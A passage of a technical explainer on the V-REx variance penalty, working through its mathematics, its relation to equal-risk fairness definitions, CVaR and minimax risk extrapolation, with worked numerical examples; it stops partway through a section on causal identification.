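# The V-REx variance penalty: equal risk across groups, its cost in average risk, and the comparison with invariant risk minimization

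## What the variance penalty is and what it measures

V-REx, short for variance risk extrapolation, is an objective for training machine-learning models on data from several sources or groups of people. Ordinary training minimises a model's average error. V-REx adds a penalty on the variance of the errors across groups, which favours models that do about equally well in all of them. David Krueger and colleagues proposed it in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) as a way to train models that keep working when the data change. Equal error in every group was already a definition of fairness, and they note the connection.

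The penalty is still in use. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes it as an optional term in a method for finding directions in a language model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as toxicity.

### Loss, risk and environment

A predictive model takes facts about a case, such as a loan application or a medical scan, and returns a prediction. A loss function scores that prediction against the actual outcome, giving higher numbers to worse predictions. Zero-one loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Squared error is the square of the difference between the prediction and the outcome.

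The risk of a model is its expected loss, which is the average loss over an unlimited supply of fresh cases from the same population. Under zero-one loss, the risk is the error rate. In practice we have only a finite sample, and its average loss estimates the risk with some error.

An environment is a subset of the data with its own distribution. It might be a hospital, a data source or a demographic group, and where the environments are groups of people the word "group" does just as well. With m environments, numbered from 1 to m, a model has m risks:

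R_e = the expected loss over cases from environment e

Whoever sets up the problem chooses the environments, and the same formula applies to quite different choices. In one task that Karlekar and colleagues study, the two environments are prompts that make a request directly and prompts that present it as role-play or a hypothetical. In another, the environments are the eight demographic groups that the statements are about.

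### Average risk and worst-group risk

The standard way to train a model is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. ERM usually averages over all examples pooled together, so larger environments have more weight. Suppose one hospital contributes 900 patients and has a risk of 0.1, while another contributes 100 and has a risk of 0.5. The pooled average is 0.14, while the plain mean of the two risks is 0.30. Here, "average risk", written R̄, means the plain mean unless environments are explicitly weighted by size.

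Either average can be good while the model does badly on one group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained image classifiers by ERM and measured their accuracy in each group. One model distinguished waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. On new pictures, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. Another model, which classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, got 94.8% on average and 41.1% in its worst group.

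One response is to minimize the worst-group risk, the largest of the R_e, instead of the average. This is the aim of group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks. The worst-group risk depends only on the group with the highest risk. If the risks are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, raising the 0.2 to 0.6 doesn't change it.

### The objective

V-REx keeps the average and adds a measure of spread. Training looks for the model that minimizes

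R̄ + βV

where

R̄ = (1/m) Σ R_e and V = (1/m) Σ (R_e − R̄)²

and both sums run over the m environments. V is the variance of the risks. To get it, take each environment's distance from the average risk, square it, and average the squares. β is a number, zero or larger, that the person training the model picks in advance, and it fixes how much average risk the training will trade for a given reduction in variance. At β = 0 the penalty disappears and what remains is ERM with environments weighted equally.

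V is an average of squares, so it is never negative, and it is zero exactly when all the risks R_e are equal. A very large β forces the risks together. If the highest and lowest risks differ by ε, those two environments alone contribute at least ε²/2 to the sum of squares, so V is at least ε²/(2m). For any fixed nonzero gap, βV grows without limit as β does, so a model with that gap eventually has a higher objective than any given model with equal risks, if one is available.

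The original paper has a slightly different expression. Krueger and colleagues add the variance to the sum of the risks, where the form above has their mean. Call their coefficient β′. Their objective is

β′V + Σ R_e = m × (R̄ + (β′/m)V)

and multiplying an objective by a positive constant does not move its minimum. The two forms therefore select the same model when β′ = mβ. With two environments, a coefficient of 10 in the paper is a β of 5 here, and with ten environments it is a β of 1. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, already write V-REx in the averaged form, with the same 1/m in the variance.

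The V-REx implementation in GOOD, a benchmark for models of graph data, adds the variance of the environments' losses to a mean that pools all examples, so larger environments count for more in the mean but not in the variance. It computes the variance with the software library PyTorch, which by default divides by m − 1 instead of m. With two environments, this doubles the penalty. These details don't change the basic method, but the same value of β may have a different effect in another implementation.

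### The penalty as a sum over pairs

The definition compares each group with the average. An equivalent formula compares the groups with each other, and for questions about equality it is often the easier one to think with:

V = (1/(2m²)) Σ_i Σ_j (R_i − R_j)²

The double sum runs over all ordered pairs, so it counts groups 1 and 2 once as (1, 2) and again as (2, 1). A group paired with itself adds nothing. To check the identity, expand the square:

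Σ_i Σ_j (R_i − R_j)² = 2m Σ R_i² − 2(Σ R_i)²

Dividing by 2m² gives (1/m) Σ R_i² − R̄², the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which is the variance.

With two groups only (1, 2) and (2, 1) survive, and 2m² is 8, so

V = (R_1 − R_2)²/4

a quarter of the squared gap. The square root of V, the standard deviation, is half the absolute gap. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, derive that same half-gap as a measure of unfairness between two groups. So in the two-group case V-REx is using something very ordinary. *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (2023) describes the absolute or squared difference between two groups as the simplest way to measure dispersion, and one that is common in work on algorithmic fairness.

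If three groups have risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the average is 0.4 and the deviations from it are −0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. Their squares, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.09, add up to 0.14, so the variance is 0.14/3, or about 0.047. The gaps between pairs of groups give the same result. They are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and their squares, 0.01, 0.16 and 0.25, add up to 0.42. Counting each pair twice gives 0.84, and dividing by 2 × 3² = 18 again gives about 0.047.

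In the pairwise version, the gap between the best and worst groups contributes 0.25 of the 0.42, or about 60%, while the gap between the two better-off groups contributes only about 2%. Because the gaps are squared, large ones dominate V and small ones add very little. For example, two groups whose risks differ by 0.01 have a V of 0.000025.

### What the number leaves out

V does not depend on the level of risk. It is zero for two groups with risks of 0.1 and 0.1, and also for two groups with risks of 0.9 and 0.9. On a yes-or-no task, a coin toss has an error rate of 0.5 in any group, so its V is also zero. Only the R̄ term in the objective distinguishes a good model from one that does equally badly in every group.

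V also doesn't show which group has the higher risk. Swapping the risks of two groups leaves V unchanged, which is perhaps desirable in a measure that gives no group special standing. The symmetry is harder to defend with three or more groups. V is 0.08 both for risks of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, where the model fails one group badly, and for risks of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, where it serves one group well and fails the other two. For any two unequal risks, raising the lower one by 0.1 also closes the gap exactly as much as lowering the higher one by 0.1.

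*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) builds a fairness objective from a one-sided measure, the mean-upper-semideviation, which adds to the average risk a penalty on the amounts by which risks exceed it. The simplest version (order 1) averages those excesses. Its penalty is the same for the two sets of risks above, about 0.13, because deviations above and below a mean always balance. The order-2 version squares the excesses before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives 0.23 when one group is badly off and 0.16 when one group is unusually well off.

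V does not measure variation among individuals within a group, because each R_e is already an average over the people in that group. Suppose everyone in group 1 has an expected loss of 0.3, while half of group 2 has 0 and the other half 0.6. Both risks are 0.3 and V is zero, despite the large difference within group 2. Likewise, a penalty over hospitals does not measure a difference between men and women in the same hospital unless someone makes each combination of hospital and sex its own environment. In the extreme case, every person is a group of one. Williamson and Menon point out that existing methods do this when they penalize the spread of losses across single examples.

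Whether V weights groups equally or by their share of the population is a matter of convention. With equal weights, a group of fifty people affects V as much as a group of five thousand. Williamson and Menon weight by population share by default, although they allow any weights. For two groups with shares p and 1 − p, the variance is then p(1 − p)(R_1 − R_2)². This is a quarter of the squared gap when the shares are equal. If one group makes up 1% of the population, it is 0.0099 of the squared gap, about 25 times less, and the penalty hardly protects the minority. In the bird data of Sagawa and colleagues, for example, the smallest group, waterbirds on land backgrounds, has 56 of the 4,795 training pictures. Equal weights look like the better default when the goal is equality between groups, although the penalty then depends heavily on a risk estimate that may rest on very few cases.

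### Why β has no natural size

V has the units of the loss squared. If the loss is in dollars, R̄ is in dollars and V is in squared dollars, so β must have units of 1/dollars for βV to be added to R̄.

Even switching from fractions to percentages changes the penalty's weight relative to the average risk. Suppose the three risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 are error rates, and β = 1. The average is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.047, roughly a tenth as large. If the same error rates are written as 20, 30 and 70 per cent, the average is 40 and the penalty is about 467, nearly twelve times as large. The penalty is now the larger term in the training objective, although the model and the groups are the same. In general, multiplying the loss by c multiplies R̄ by c and V by c², so keeping the same trade-off requires dividing β by c.

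Xie and colleagues avoid this by penalizing the standard deviation, which has the same units as the loss, so the penalty's weight means the same thing when the loss is rescaled. Both penalties rank models in the same order from least to most unequal, but they trade inequality against average risk differently. With two groups, halving the gap between their risks halves the standard deviation and cuts V to a quarter.

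Krueger and colleagues searched very different ranges of the penalty weight β for different tasks. For Colored MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, they searched between 100 and 1,000,000. For VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources, they searched between 0.0001 and 10. The scale of the loss is surely not the only reason the ranges differ so much, but whether a given β is large depends on the task and the loss.

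### A two-group example

In a simple example, a model has no information about anyone and predicts the same number, t, for every person. The loss is squared error. There are two groups of equal size. Outcomes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.1 in group 1, and a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.3 in group 2.

The expected squared error of a constant prediction is the variance of the outcomes plus the squared distance between the prediction and their mean. So

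R_1 = 0.1 + t²

R_2 = 1.3 + (1 − t)²

The 0.1 and the 1.3 are noise that no choice of t can remove. The rest of the risk depends on t, and is lowest at t = 0 for group 1 and at t = 1 for group 2.

ERM minimizes the average,

R̄ = 0.7 + (t² + (1 − t)²)/2

The slope of this expression is 2t − 1, which is zero at t = 0.5, halfway between the two means. At that point, R_1 = 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 and R_2 = 1.3 + 0.25 = 1.55. The average risk is 0.95 and the worst-group risk is 1.55. The gap between the two risks is 1.2, and V is a quarter of its square, or 0.36.

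## The case for equal risk as a definition of fairness

Two years before V-REx, researchers in algorithmic fairness proposed that a predictor is fair when its risk is the same in every group. They valued equal risk for its own sake, regardless of how it affected performance on new data.

Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, start from the worry that an attribute such as race or sex may unfairly influence a classifier's decisions. Their definition covers only people whose true outcome is positive, such as loan applicants who would repay. For two groups a and b, a model is ε-fair if

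|R_a⁺ − R_b⁺| ≤ ε

where R_a⁺ is the expected loss over the positive members of group a. The number ε is the amount of unfairness that the person training the model will tolerate.

Williamson and Menon drop the restriction to positives and allow any number of groups. They call a predictor perfectly fair if all groups have the same expected loss, which is exactly the condition V = 0. They reason that the loss should capture everything that matters about the task apart from fairness. If it does, equal risk means that the model performs equally well for every group. The same definition works for yes-or-no decisions, for numerical predictions, and even for groups defined by a continuous attribute such as income. As precedents, they cite Donini and colleagues and welfare-based definitions, which call a classifier fair if it distributes benefits equally, where benefit means negative loss.

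### How the choice of loss changes the criterion

Under zero-one loss, equal risk means equal error rates. If the comparison covers only examples whose true label is positive, the only possible error is to classify one as negative. Equal risk then means that the true positive rate, the share of positives the model correctly identifies, is the same in each group. This criterion is called equal opportunity, and Donini and colleagues recover it from their definition by setting ε to zero.

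Under the linear loss (1 − yf)/2, where the outcome y is +1 or −1 and f is the model's score, equal risk among positives means equal average scores. This doesn't guarantee that the model accepts the same share of positives in each group. Suppose all the positives in group a score 0.2, while half of those in group b score 1 and the other half −0.6. Both averages are 0.2, but a model that accepts every score above zero accepts all of the positives in group a and half of those in group b.

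The distinction matters because they train with the linear version, as the zero-one constraint is too hard to optimize directly. They prove that the two gaps are close when scores are, on average, close to +1 or −1 in the right places, and the method did narrow the gap in true positive rates. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting who has a high income, a standard nonlinear classifier with access to the group attribute had an accuracy of 84% and a gap of 0.18, while theirs had 81% and 0.01. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the gap for linear classifiers fell from 0.17 to 0.04 with accuracy unchanged at 76%. They only used datasets on which an ordinary classifier had a gap above 0.1.

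*Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) extends the definition to regression and numerical attributes. *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (2020) generalizes the restriction to positives with "conditional risk parity", which requires equal risk among people who share some further characteristic, such as the true outcome.

### What equal risk does not imply

Three other criteria are common in work on fairness:

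- Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of group. For a yes-or-no decision, each group must have the same share of yeses.
- Equalized odds requires this independence among people with the same true outcome. The true positive rate must be equal across groups, and so must the false positive rate, the share of negatives to whom the model says yes.
- Sufficiency requires a given prediction to mean the same about the outcome in every group. It has a close link to invariant risk minimization, the main rival to V-REx.

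Equal risk implies none of them. Here is a lender's record with two groups of 100 applicants, half of whom would repay in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 30 | 50 |
| Would repay, refused | 20 | 0 |
| Would default, approved | 0 | 20 |
| Would default, refused | 50 | 30 |
| **Error rate** | **20%** | **20%** |
| Share approved | 30% | 70% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 100% |
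| False positive rate | 0% | 40% |
| Share of approved who would repay | 100% | 71% |
| Share of refused who would repay | 29% | 0% |

With zero-one loss, V is zero and the model is perfectly fair by Williamson and Menon's definition. But its mistakes in group A are all refusals of good applicants, and its mistakes in group B are all loans to people who will default. The model violates demographic parity because the shares approved differ between the groups. It violates equalized odds because the true and false positive rates differ, and the difference in true positive rates is enough to violate equal opportunity. It also violates sufficiency because the groups differ in the last two rows.

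Equalized odds does not imply equal risk either. If the true positive rate is 90% and the false positive rate is 30% in both groups, the error rate is 20% in a group where half the applicants would repay and 28% in a group where only a tenth would.

A defender of equal risk can reply that zero-one loss is the wrong loss for lending. If refusing a good applicant has a loss of 5 and lending to a defaulter has a loss of 1, the risks in the table become 1.0 for group A and 0.2 for group B, and the model is no longer fair by this definition. This seems right to me, but it means that most of the moral judgment lies in choosing the loss.

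When a speech recognizer mishears someone, any mistake harms that person, so equal average loss is a natural standard. In lending, the two kinds of mistake, refusing someone who would repay and lending to someone who would not, harm different people. *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (Khani, Raghunathan and Liang, 2019) also uses the lending example, and addresses the problem by computing the variance separately for people with each true outcome and then averaging the results.

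### Seven axioms for a fairness score

Perfect equality is rarely attainable, so Williamson and Menon also need a measure of approximate fairness. They take any measure D of how much the group risks deviate from being constant, and train the model to minimize

average risk + λD

where λ plays the part of β. V-REx has this form, with the variance as D. Unlike Donini and colleagues, they use the same loss in both terms.

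They judge which measures are sensible by seven axioms for the whole score, most of which come from the mathematics of financial risk. The table states each axiom in plain words and shows whether the V-REx objective and the standard-deviation version satisfy it when the groups are weighted equally and β and λ are positive.

| Axiom | Requirement | R̄ + βV | R̄ + λ√V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convexity | A mixture of two sets of risks scores no more than the same mixture of their scores | Holds | Holds |
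| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every risk doubles the score, and likewise for any other positive multiple | Fails | Holds |
| Monotonicity | If no group's risk rises, the score does not rise | Fails | Fails if λ is too large |
| Lower semicontinuity | If sets of risks scoring at most C approach a limit, the limit also scores at most C | Holds | Holds |
| Translation invariance | Adding C to every risk adds C to the score | Holds | Holds |
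| Aversity | Unequal risks score more than their average | Holds | Holds |
| Law invariance | Only the distribution of risks matters, not which group has which risk | Holds | Holds |

The V-REx objective is convex in the risks because the variance penalty V is a sum of squared differences between them. It is also continuous, and therefore lower semicontinuous. Adding a positive constant to every risk raises the average without changing V, and swapping groups changes neither.

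Positive homogeneity fails because V grows with the square of the risks, which is also why a suitable β depends on the scale of the risks. In an appendix, Williamson and Menon call this axiom "desirable but not essential" and say that relaxing any of the others would cause problems.

The failure of monotonicity is more serious. If one group's risk R_e rises slightly, the V-REx objective changes at the rate

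(1/m)(1 + 2β(R_e − R̄))

The derivative of the objective with respect to R_e is negative whenever R_e is more than 1/(2β) below the average. Making the model worse for that group, without helping any other, then lowers the objective and so counts as an improvement. With β = 4, for example, the objective is 1.5 when the risks are 0 and 1, but only 1 when both are 1. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the derivative can't be negative for any β up to 1/2. At β = 100, it is negative for any group whose risk is more than 0.005 below the average. Many people don't think such levelling down makes a model fairer.

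### Why convexity in the risks is not enough

Convexity is useful in training because every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. Training adjusts the model's parameters, so the objective must be convex in the parameters to guarantee this. It is if each risk is convex in the parameters and the score is convex and nondecreasing in the risks.

The proof uses the midpoint between two parameter settings, where each group's risk is at most the average of its risks at the two settings. Because the score is monotone, its value at the midpoint is at most its value at those averaged risks. Because the score is also convex, this value is at most the average of the scores at the two settings. Without monotonicity, the first inequality for the score can fail.

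It does fail in a very small example. A model predicts t times x, with squared error as the loss. In group 1, x is always 1 and the outcome is always 0, so R_1 = t². In group 2, x is always 0 and the outcome is 1 or −1, so R_2 = 1 whatever t is. Both risks are convex in t. With β = 4, the V-REx objective is

(1 + t²)/2 + (1 − t²)²

This is 1 at t = −1 and t = 1, but 1.5 at their midpoint, t = 0. It has two minima, near t = −0.87 and t = 0.87, and the ERM solution, t = 0, is the local maximum between them.

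For linear models with a convex loss, adding the V-REx penalty can remove the guarantee that training will find the best solution. Neural networks lack this guarantee even without the penalty, because their risks are not convex in their parameters.

### A correction about the standard deviation

The score with a standard deviation, R̄ + λ√V, is convex for every positive λ, so Williamson and Menon are mistaken when they remark that it falls outside their scheme because it is not convex. The axiom it can violate is monotonicity.

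To prove convexity, we put the groups' deviations from the average risk, R_e − R̄, into a vector. The standard deviation √V is this vector's length divided by √m. If we mix two sets of risks in proportions a and 1 − a, their deviations mix in the same proportions. The length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, so the standard deviation of the mixture is at most a times the first standard deviation plus 1 − a times the second. The average risk of the mixture equals the same weighted sum of the two average risks, so adding it preserves the inequality.

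This is consistent with the theory that Williamson and Menon build on. In *The Fundamental Risk Quadrangle in Risk Management, Optimization and Statistical Estimation*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2011) give the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation as an example of a subadditive measure, meaning that the score of a sum is at most the sum of the scores. For a positively homogeneous measure, subadditivity is equivalent to convexity. They note that the version with the variance is not subadditive. It is still convex, which is possible because it is not positively homogeneous.

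Two groups are enough for a counterexample to monotonicity. With λ = 2, risks of 0 and 1 have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so they score 1.5. Risks of 1 and 1 have a lower score of 1, although one group is worse off and the other is unchanged.

A theorem that Williamson and Menon quote from the same theory shows when this can happen. The score is monotone only if the deviation term never exceeds the gap between the average risk and the highest risk. For m equally weighted groups, the standard deviation is largest relative to that gap when one group has a low risk and all the others have the same high risk. It is then √(m − 1) times the gap, so the score is monotone exactly when λ ≤ 1/√(m − 1). This limit is 1 for two groups, 1/2 for five and 1/3 for ten. Below it, the standard-deviation score satisfies all seven axioms.

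### Conditional value at risk

The measure that Williamson and Menon recommend is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance. Applied to groups, it is the average risk in the worst-off share 1 − α of the distribution, where α is between 0 and 1. For three equally weighted groups with risks of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, CVaR is 0.5 at α = 1/3, the average of the two highest risks. At α = 2/3 only the highest is left, and CVaR is 0.7. (Their simplified formula for n equal groups averages the nα highest risks, but by their own definition the number should be n(1 − α).)

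As α approaches 0, CVaR becomes the average risk. Williamson and Menon associate this limit with the economist John Harsanyi, whose impartial observer judges a society by average welfare. As α approaches 1, CVaR becomes the worst-group risk, which they associate with the philosopher John Rawls and the principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. They also cite an experiment by Traub and colleagues (2005) in which a position between these two best fitted people's attitudes.

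For training, they use an equivalent formula:

CVaR = the minimum over ρ of ρ + (1/(1 − α)) × the average of max(R_e − ρ, 0)

For a fixed threshold ρ, groups with risks below ρ contribute nothing, so training concentrates on the others. CVaR satisfies all seven axioms, so it is convex in the parameters whenever the risks are. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) instead defines CVaR as the highest average risk over all reweightings of the groups that increase no group's weight by more than a fixed factor.

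In the simplest case, with two equally weighted groups, their remark rules out the same measure they recommend. For α up to 1/2, CVaR equals the standard-deviation score R̄ + λ√V with λ = α/(1 − α). At α = 1/2, λ is 1 and both equal the higher of the two risks, because √V is half the gap between them.

Under CVaR, as under any monotone score, risks of 0.3 and 0.3 never score better than risks of 0.1 and 0.3. Minimizing CVaR can therefore leave groups with unequal risks, which is imperfectly fair by Williamson and Menon's own definition. Their axioms fit a concern for the worst-off groups better than a demand for equality as such. V-REx with a large β fits the demand for equality.

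They tested CVaR on a synthetic dataset from Donini and colleagues and on Adult, with men and women as the groups. They trained linear models with nine values of α, from 0.1 to 0.9, on 100 random splits of the data. As α rose, the gap between the two groups' risks fell and their average rose. On a single split, they also compared CVaR with a standard classifier and with the method of Donini and colleagues, and found that CVaR gave relatively favourable trade-offs for suitable values of α.

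This is fairly weak evidence for a general framework. Both datasets have only two groups. With two groups, the training formula gives the worst-group risk for every α from 0.5 upwards, so five of the nine settings have the same objective. The experiments also measure fairness with the smooth training loss, not with error rates, although an appendix plots other measures.

*Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) applies CVaR to auditing, using the gaps between groups and the average instead of the risks themselves. In its strictest limit, the test considers only the largest gap, and lower values of α make it more lenient.

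### From a small variance to a guarantee for each group

A low V would be of little use as a fairness measure if one group could still be far from the average. Khani and colleagues show how closely the two are related. Their maximum weighted loss discrepancy is the largest value, over all groups g, of

w(g) × |R_g − R|

where R is the risk over the whole population and w(g) is a weight between 0 and 1 that expresses how much the group matters. If w is 1 for a few listed groups and 0 for all others, this is the largest gap between a listed group and the population. They are more interested in protecting groups that nobody has listed. Giving every possible group a weight of 1 makes the quantity impossible to estimate from finite samples, so they let the weight shrink with the group's size.

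Their main result uses the square root of the group's share of the population as its weight. Call the resulting discrepancy M. For losses between 0 and 1,

M ≤ standard deviation of individual losses ≤ M√(2 − 4 ln M)

If M is 0.1, for example, the standard deviation is between 0.1 and about 0.33. The first inequality follows from splitting the variance of individual losses into the variance within and between two groups, a given group and everyone else. The between-group variance is at least the given group's share of the population times the squared gap between its risk and the population risk. The gap is therefore at most the standard deviation divided by the square root of the share. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the risk of a group that makes up a quarter of the population can be at most 0.4 from the average. For a group of 1% the bound is 2, which is uninformative when losses can't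 exceed 1.

They also define a "coarse loss variance". To compute it, they average the losses of everyone with the same sensitive attributes, such as race and sex, and then take the variance of those averages. This is V with groups weighted by size, and the same two inequalities hold for groups defined by those attributes. It does not protect other groups. In their illustration, the sensitive attributes are colour and height, and the coarse variance is zero, but people with hats have an average loss of 1, compared with 0.5 for the population.

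Equal weights give a bound that does not depend on a group's size. If one group's risk is a distance d from the average, the other groups' deviations must add up to the same distance in the opposite direction, so their squares add up to at least d²/(m − 1). It follows that

d ≤ √((m − 1)V)

With five groups and a V of 0.0025, no group's risk can differ from the average by more than 0.1, however small the group is. This is another reason to weight the groups equally if the aim is equality between named groups.

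### Equal risk as a goal and as a method

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* cites Donini and colleagues and Williamson and Menon, and describes V-REx as similar to Williamson and Menon's proposal. According to the paper, equal risk across the training groups is the "goal" in fairness, while V-REx uses it as a "method" of generalizing to new data.

The right test depends on whether equal risk is the goal or a method. If it is the goal, the test is the gap in risk between the same groups on new cases, and good performance elsewhere does not make up for a large gap. If it is a method, equal training risks have no value in themselves, so worse performance on the training environments is justified only if the model does enough better on environments it has never seen.

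## The case for equal risk as a means to robustness

A model trained on data from some hospitals may have to work in others. No training method can prepare it for every possible change, so we have to assume something about the new environments where it might be used. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al.) assumes that new environments will differ from the training environments in the same ways the training environments differ from each other, but possibly by more. It argues that equal risk across the training environments protects a model against such changes.

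### From mixtures to negative weights

Group DRO already protects against one kind of change, in which a new environment is a mixture of the training environments. If a share λ_e of the new environment's cases comes from environment e, its risk is the weighted average Σ λ_e R_e. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the worst training environment. By minimizing the worst-group risk, group DRO therefore minimizes the worst risk over all mixtures.

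Krueger and colleagues extend this to weights below zero. The weights must still add up to 1, but each can go down to a chosen minimum, λ_min. Their method, minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx), minimizes the largest weighted sum of risks that this rule allows. To get the largest sum, we give every environment except the worst the minimum weight. The worst gets the remainder, 1 − (m − 1)λ_min, and the sum is

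(1 − mλ_min) max R_e + λ_min Σ R_e

If two environments have risks of 0.2 and 0.4, the objective at λ_min = 0 is 0.4, the worst-group risk. At λ_min = −1, the objective puts a weight of 2 on the higher risk and −1 on the lower, which gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6. Moving from the better environment to the worse one adds 0.2 to the risk, and another step of the same size would bring it to 0.6.

This can change which model is best. Suppose a model can diagnose patients from signs of the disease or from the type of scanner that took the image. At the two training hospitals, sicker patients mostly go to one scanner.

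| Error rate | Uses the scanner | Uses signs of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 10% | 25% |
| Hospital 2 | 20% | 25% |
| Average | 15% | 25% |
| MM-REx objective, λ_min = −1 | 30% | 25% |
| New hospital that mostly reverses the use of scanners | 90% | 25% |

ERM and group DRO both select the predictor that relies on the scanner. MM-REx at λ_min = −1 selects the one that relies on signs of disease, as does V-REx once β exceeds 40. Colored MNIST has the same structure, with colour in place of the scanner.

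### The risk plane

If we plot the weighted sum of two environments' risks against the weight on one of them, we get a straight line that passes through the two training risks and continues beyond them. With three environments we get a plane, and Krueger and colleagues use the term "risk plane" for any number of environments. When the training risks are equal, the risk plane is horizontal.

If the distribution of a new environment is exactly a weighted sum of the training distributions, with weights that add up to 1, its risk is the same weighted sum of the training risks. When those all equal r, the new risk is also r, however far the weights extrapolate. If they are only nearly equal, the new risk satisfies

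|R_new − R̄| ≤ √(mV) × √(Σ (λ_e − 1/m)²)

The hospital in the last row of the table has weights of −7 and 8, so a gap of only 0.02 between the training risks puts its risk 0.15 away from their average. Protection against a large shift therefore requires the training risks to be very nearly equal.

The protection covers only directions in which the training environments differ, and m environments give at most m − 1 of these. If the scanner had pointed to the wrong diagnosis in 10% of cases at both hospitals, the scanner-based model would have had equal risks and no penalty.

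Real changes are also rarely exact weighted sums of the training distributions. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study inputs such as images, which depend in complicated ways on hidden features. Some of these features have a stable relation to the label, while for others the relation varies between environments. They prove that a non-linear model can closely match the best stable model on the training environments and still rely on the unstable features in environments that differ enough from those. Its accuracy is almost zero where the relation of the unstable features to the label is reversed. The paper is mainly about IRM but extends the results to the variance penalty. The theorem shows that a small penalty can't rule out such a model, not that training will find one.

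### Why negative weights can mean negative probabilities

A weighted sum with negative weights may not describe any possible environment. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with four training environments and two yes-or-no features. The first feature occurs with frequency 0.4 or 0.6 and the second with frequency 0.1 or 0.9, with one environment for each combination. At λ_min = −1/2, the most extreme weights are 2.5 for one environment and −0.5 for each of the others. If the environment with frequencies 0.6 and 0.9 gets the weight of 2.5, the extrapolated frequencies are 0.8 and 1.7. The second is impossible because the feature would then be absent with probability −0.7.

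Training can still minimize the weighted sum of risks, but no population has that risk. Training may then reduce accuracy in possible environments to protect against impossible ones. Krueger and colleagues leave open how negative probabilities affect the solutions.

In *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) doubt that MM-REx captures what makes extrapolation hard, because its objective is just a fixed combination of average and worst-group risk. They instead analyse a repeated game in which, each round, a learner picks a model and an adversary picks the weights on the environments. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight.

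If the weights can't be negative, ERM on everything seen so far achieves the slowest possible growth in regret, which is logarithmic in the number of rounds T. If they can be negative, regret must grow at least as fast as √T, and a noisy version of ERM achieves this rate if it can solve a hard optimization problem. In this second case, even making the regret per round shrink towards zero is NP-hard, including when the adversary fixes all its choices in advance. The paper concludes that nothing improves on ERM in this game without further assumptions. However, the learner can retrain after each round, unlike a model that a hospital installs once.

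### How V-REx relates to MM-REx

The MM-REx objective can also be written as

R̄ + (1 − mλ_min)(max R_e − R̄)

This is the average risk plus a penalty on the gap between the worst risk and the average. With two environments, that gap is half the difference between the risks, so the two objectives are

MM-REx: R̄ + (1/2 − λ_min)|R_1 − R_2|

V-REx: R̄ + (β/4)(R_1 − R_2)²

MM-REx penalizes the absolute gap in risk between groups, and V-REx penalizes the squared gap. Both force the risks to be exactly equal in the limit, MM-REx as λ_min goes to −∞ and V-REx as β goes to ∞.

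With three groups, the variance V and the gap that MM-REx penalizes can rank the inequality of risks differently. V is the same for risks of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 as for 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, but the gap is 0.4 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

Xie and colleagues point out that V-REx was not derived from extrapolation, and show that a penalty on the standard deviation can be derived that way. The weights must add up to 1 and stay within a fixed distance of equal weights, but they may be negative. The worst-case weights differ from equal weights in proportion to each group's deviation from the average risk, which gives R̄ plus a multiple of √V. With two environments, this objective is the same as MM-REx. Xie and colleagues also call the two objectives equivalent in general, but in their argument the multiple can differ between models. The three-group example shows that no single multiple works,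 since √V is the same for both sets of risks.

No weight can become negative if the multiple is at most 1/√(m − 1), the same limit below which the standard-deviation score is monotone. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) studies robust optimization over the losses of individual examples. This method approximately penalizes the variance of those losses but counts only downside risk.

A negative weight on a group's risk means that the objective improves when the group does worse. The gradient of V-REx is a weighted sum of the gradients of the group risks. The weights add up to 1, and a group's weight is negative when its risk is more than 1/(2β) below the average. Levelling down, which looked like a defect in a fairness measure, is therefore the same thing as extrapolation. In MM-REx, at any negative λ_min, every group except the worst has a negative weight, however small the gap in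 risk.

The weights in V-REx change smoothly and approach 1/m as the risks come together. In MM-REx with two groups and λ_min = −1, the group with the higher risk has weight 2 and the other has weight −1, and the weights swap abruptly when the other group's risk becomes higher. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx more stable and effective than MM-REx, and suggest that its smoother gradients may be the reason.

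### When equal risks identify causes

A model that predicts an outcome from its causes keeps working when other relationships change. For example, the use of cough medicine may predict lung disease until doctors start prescribing something else. Krueger and colleagues prove two theorems in which equal risks lead to the causal model. They make three assumptions:

- The inputs include all the direct causes of the outcome.
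- The environments correspond to interventions on the inputs, which leave the process that produces the outcome from its causes unchanged.
- The outcome is equally hard to predict at every input, so the best achievable expected loss is the same everywhere.

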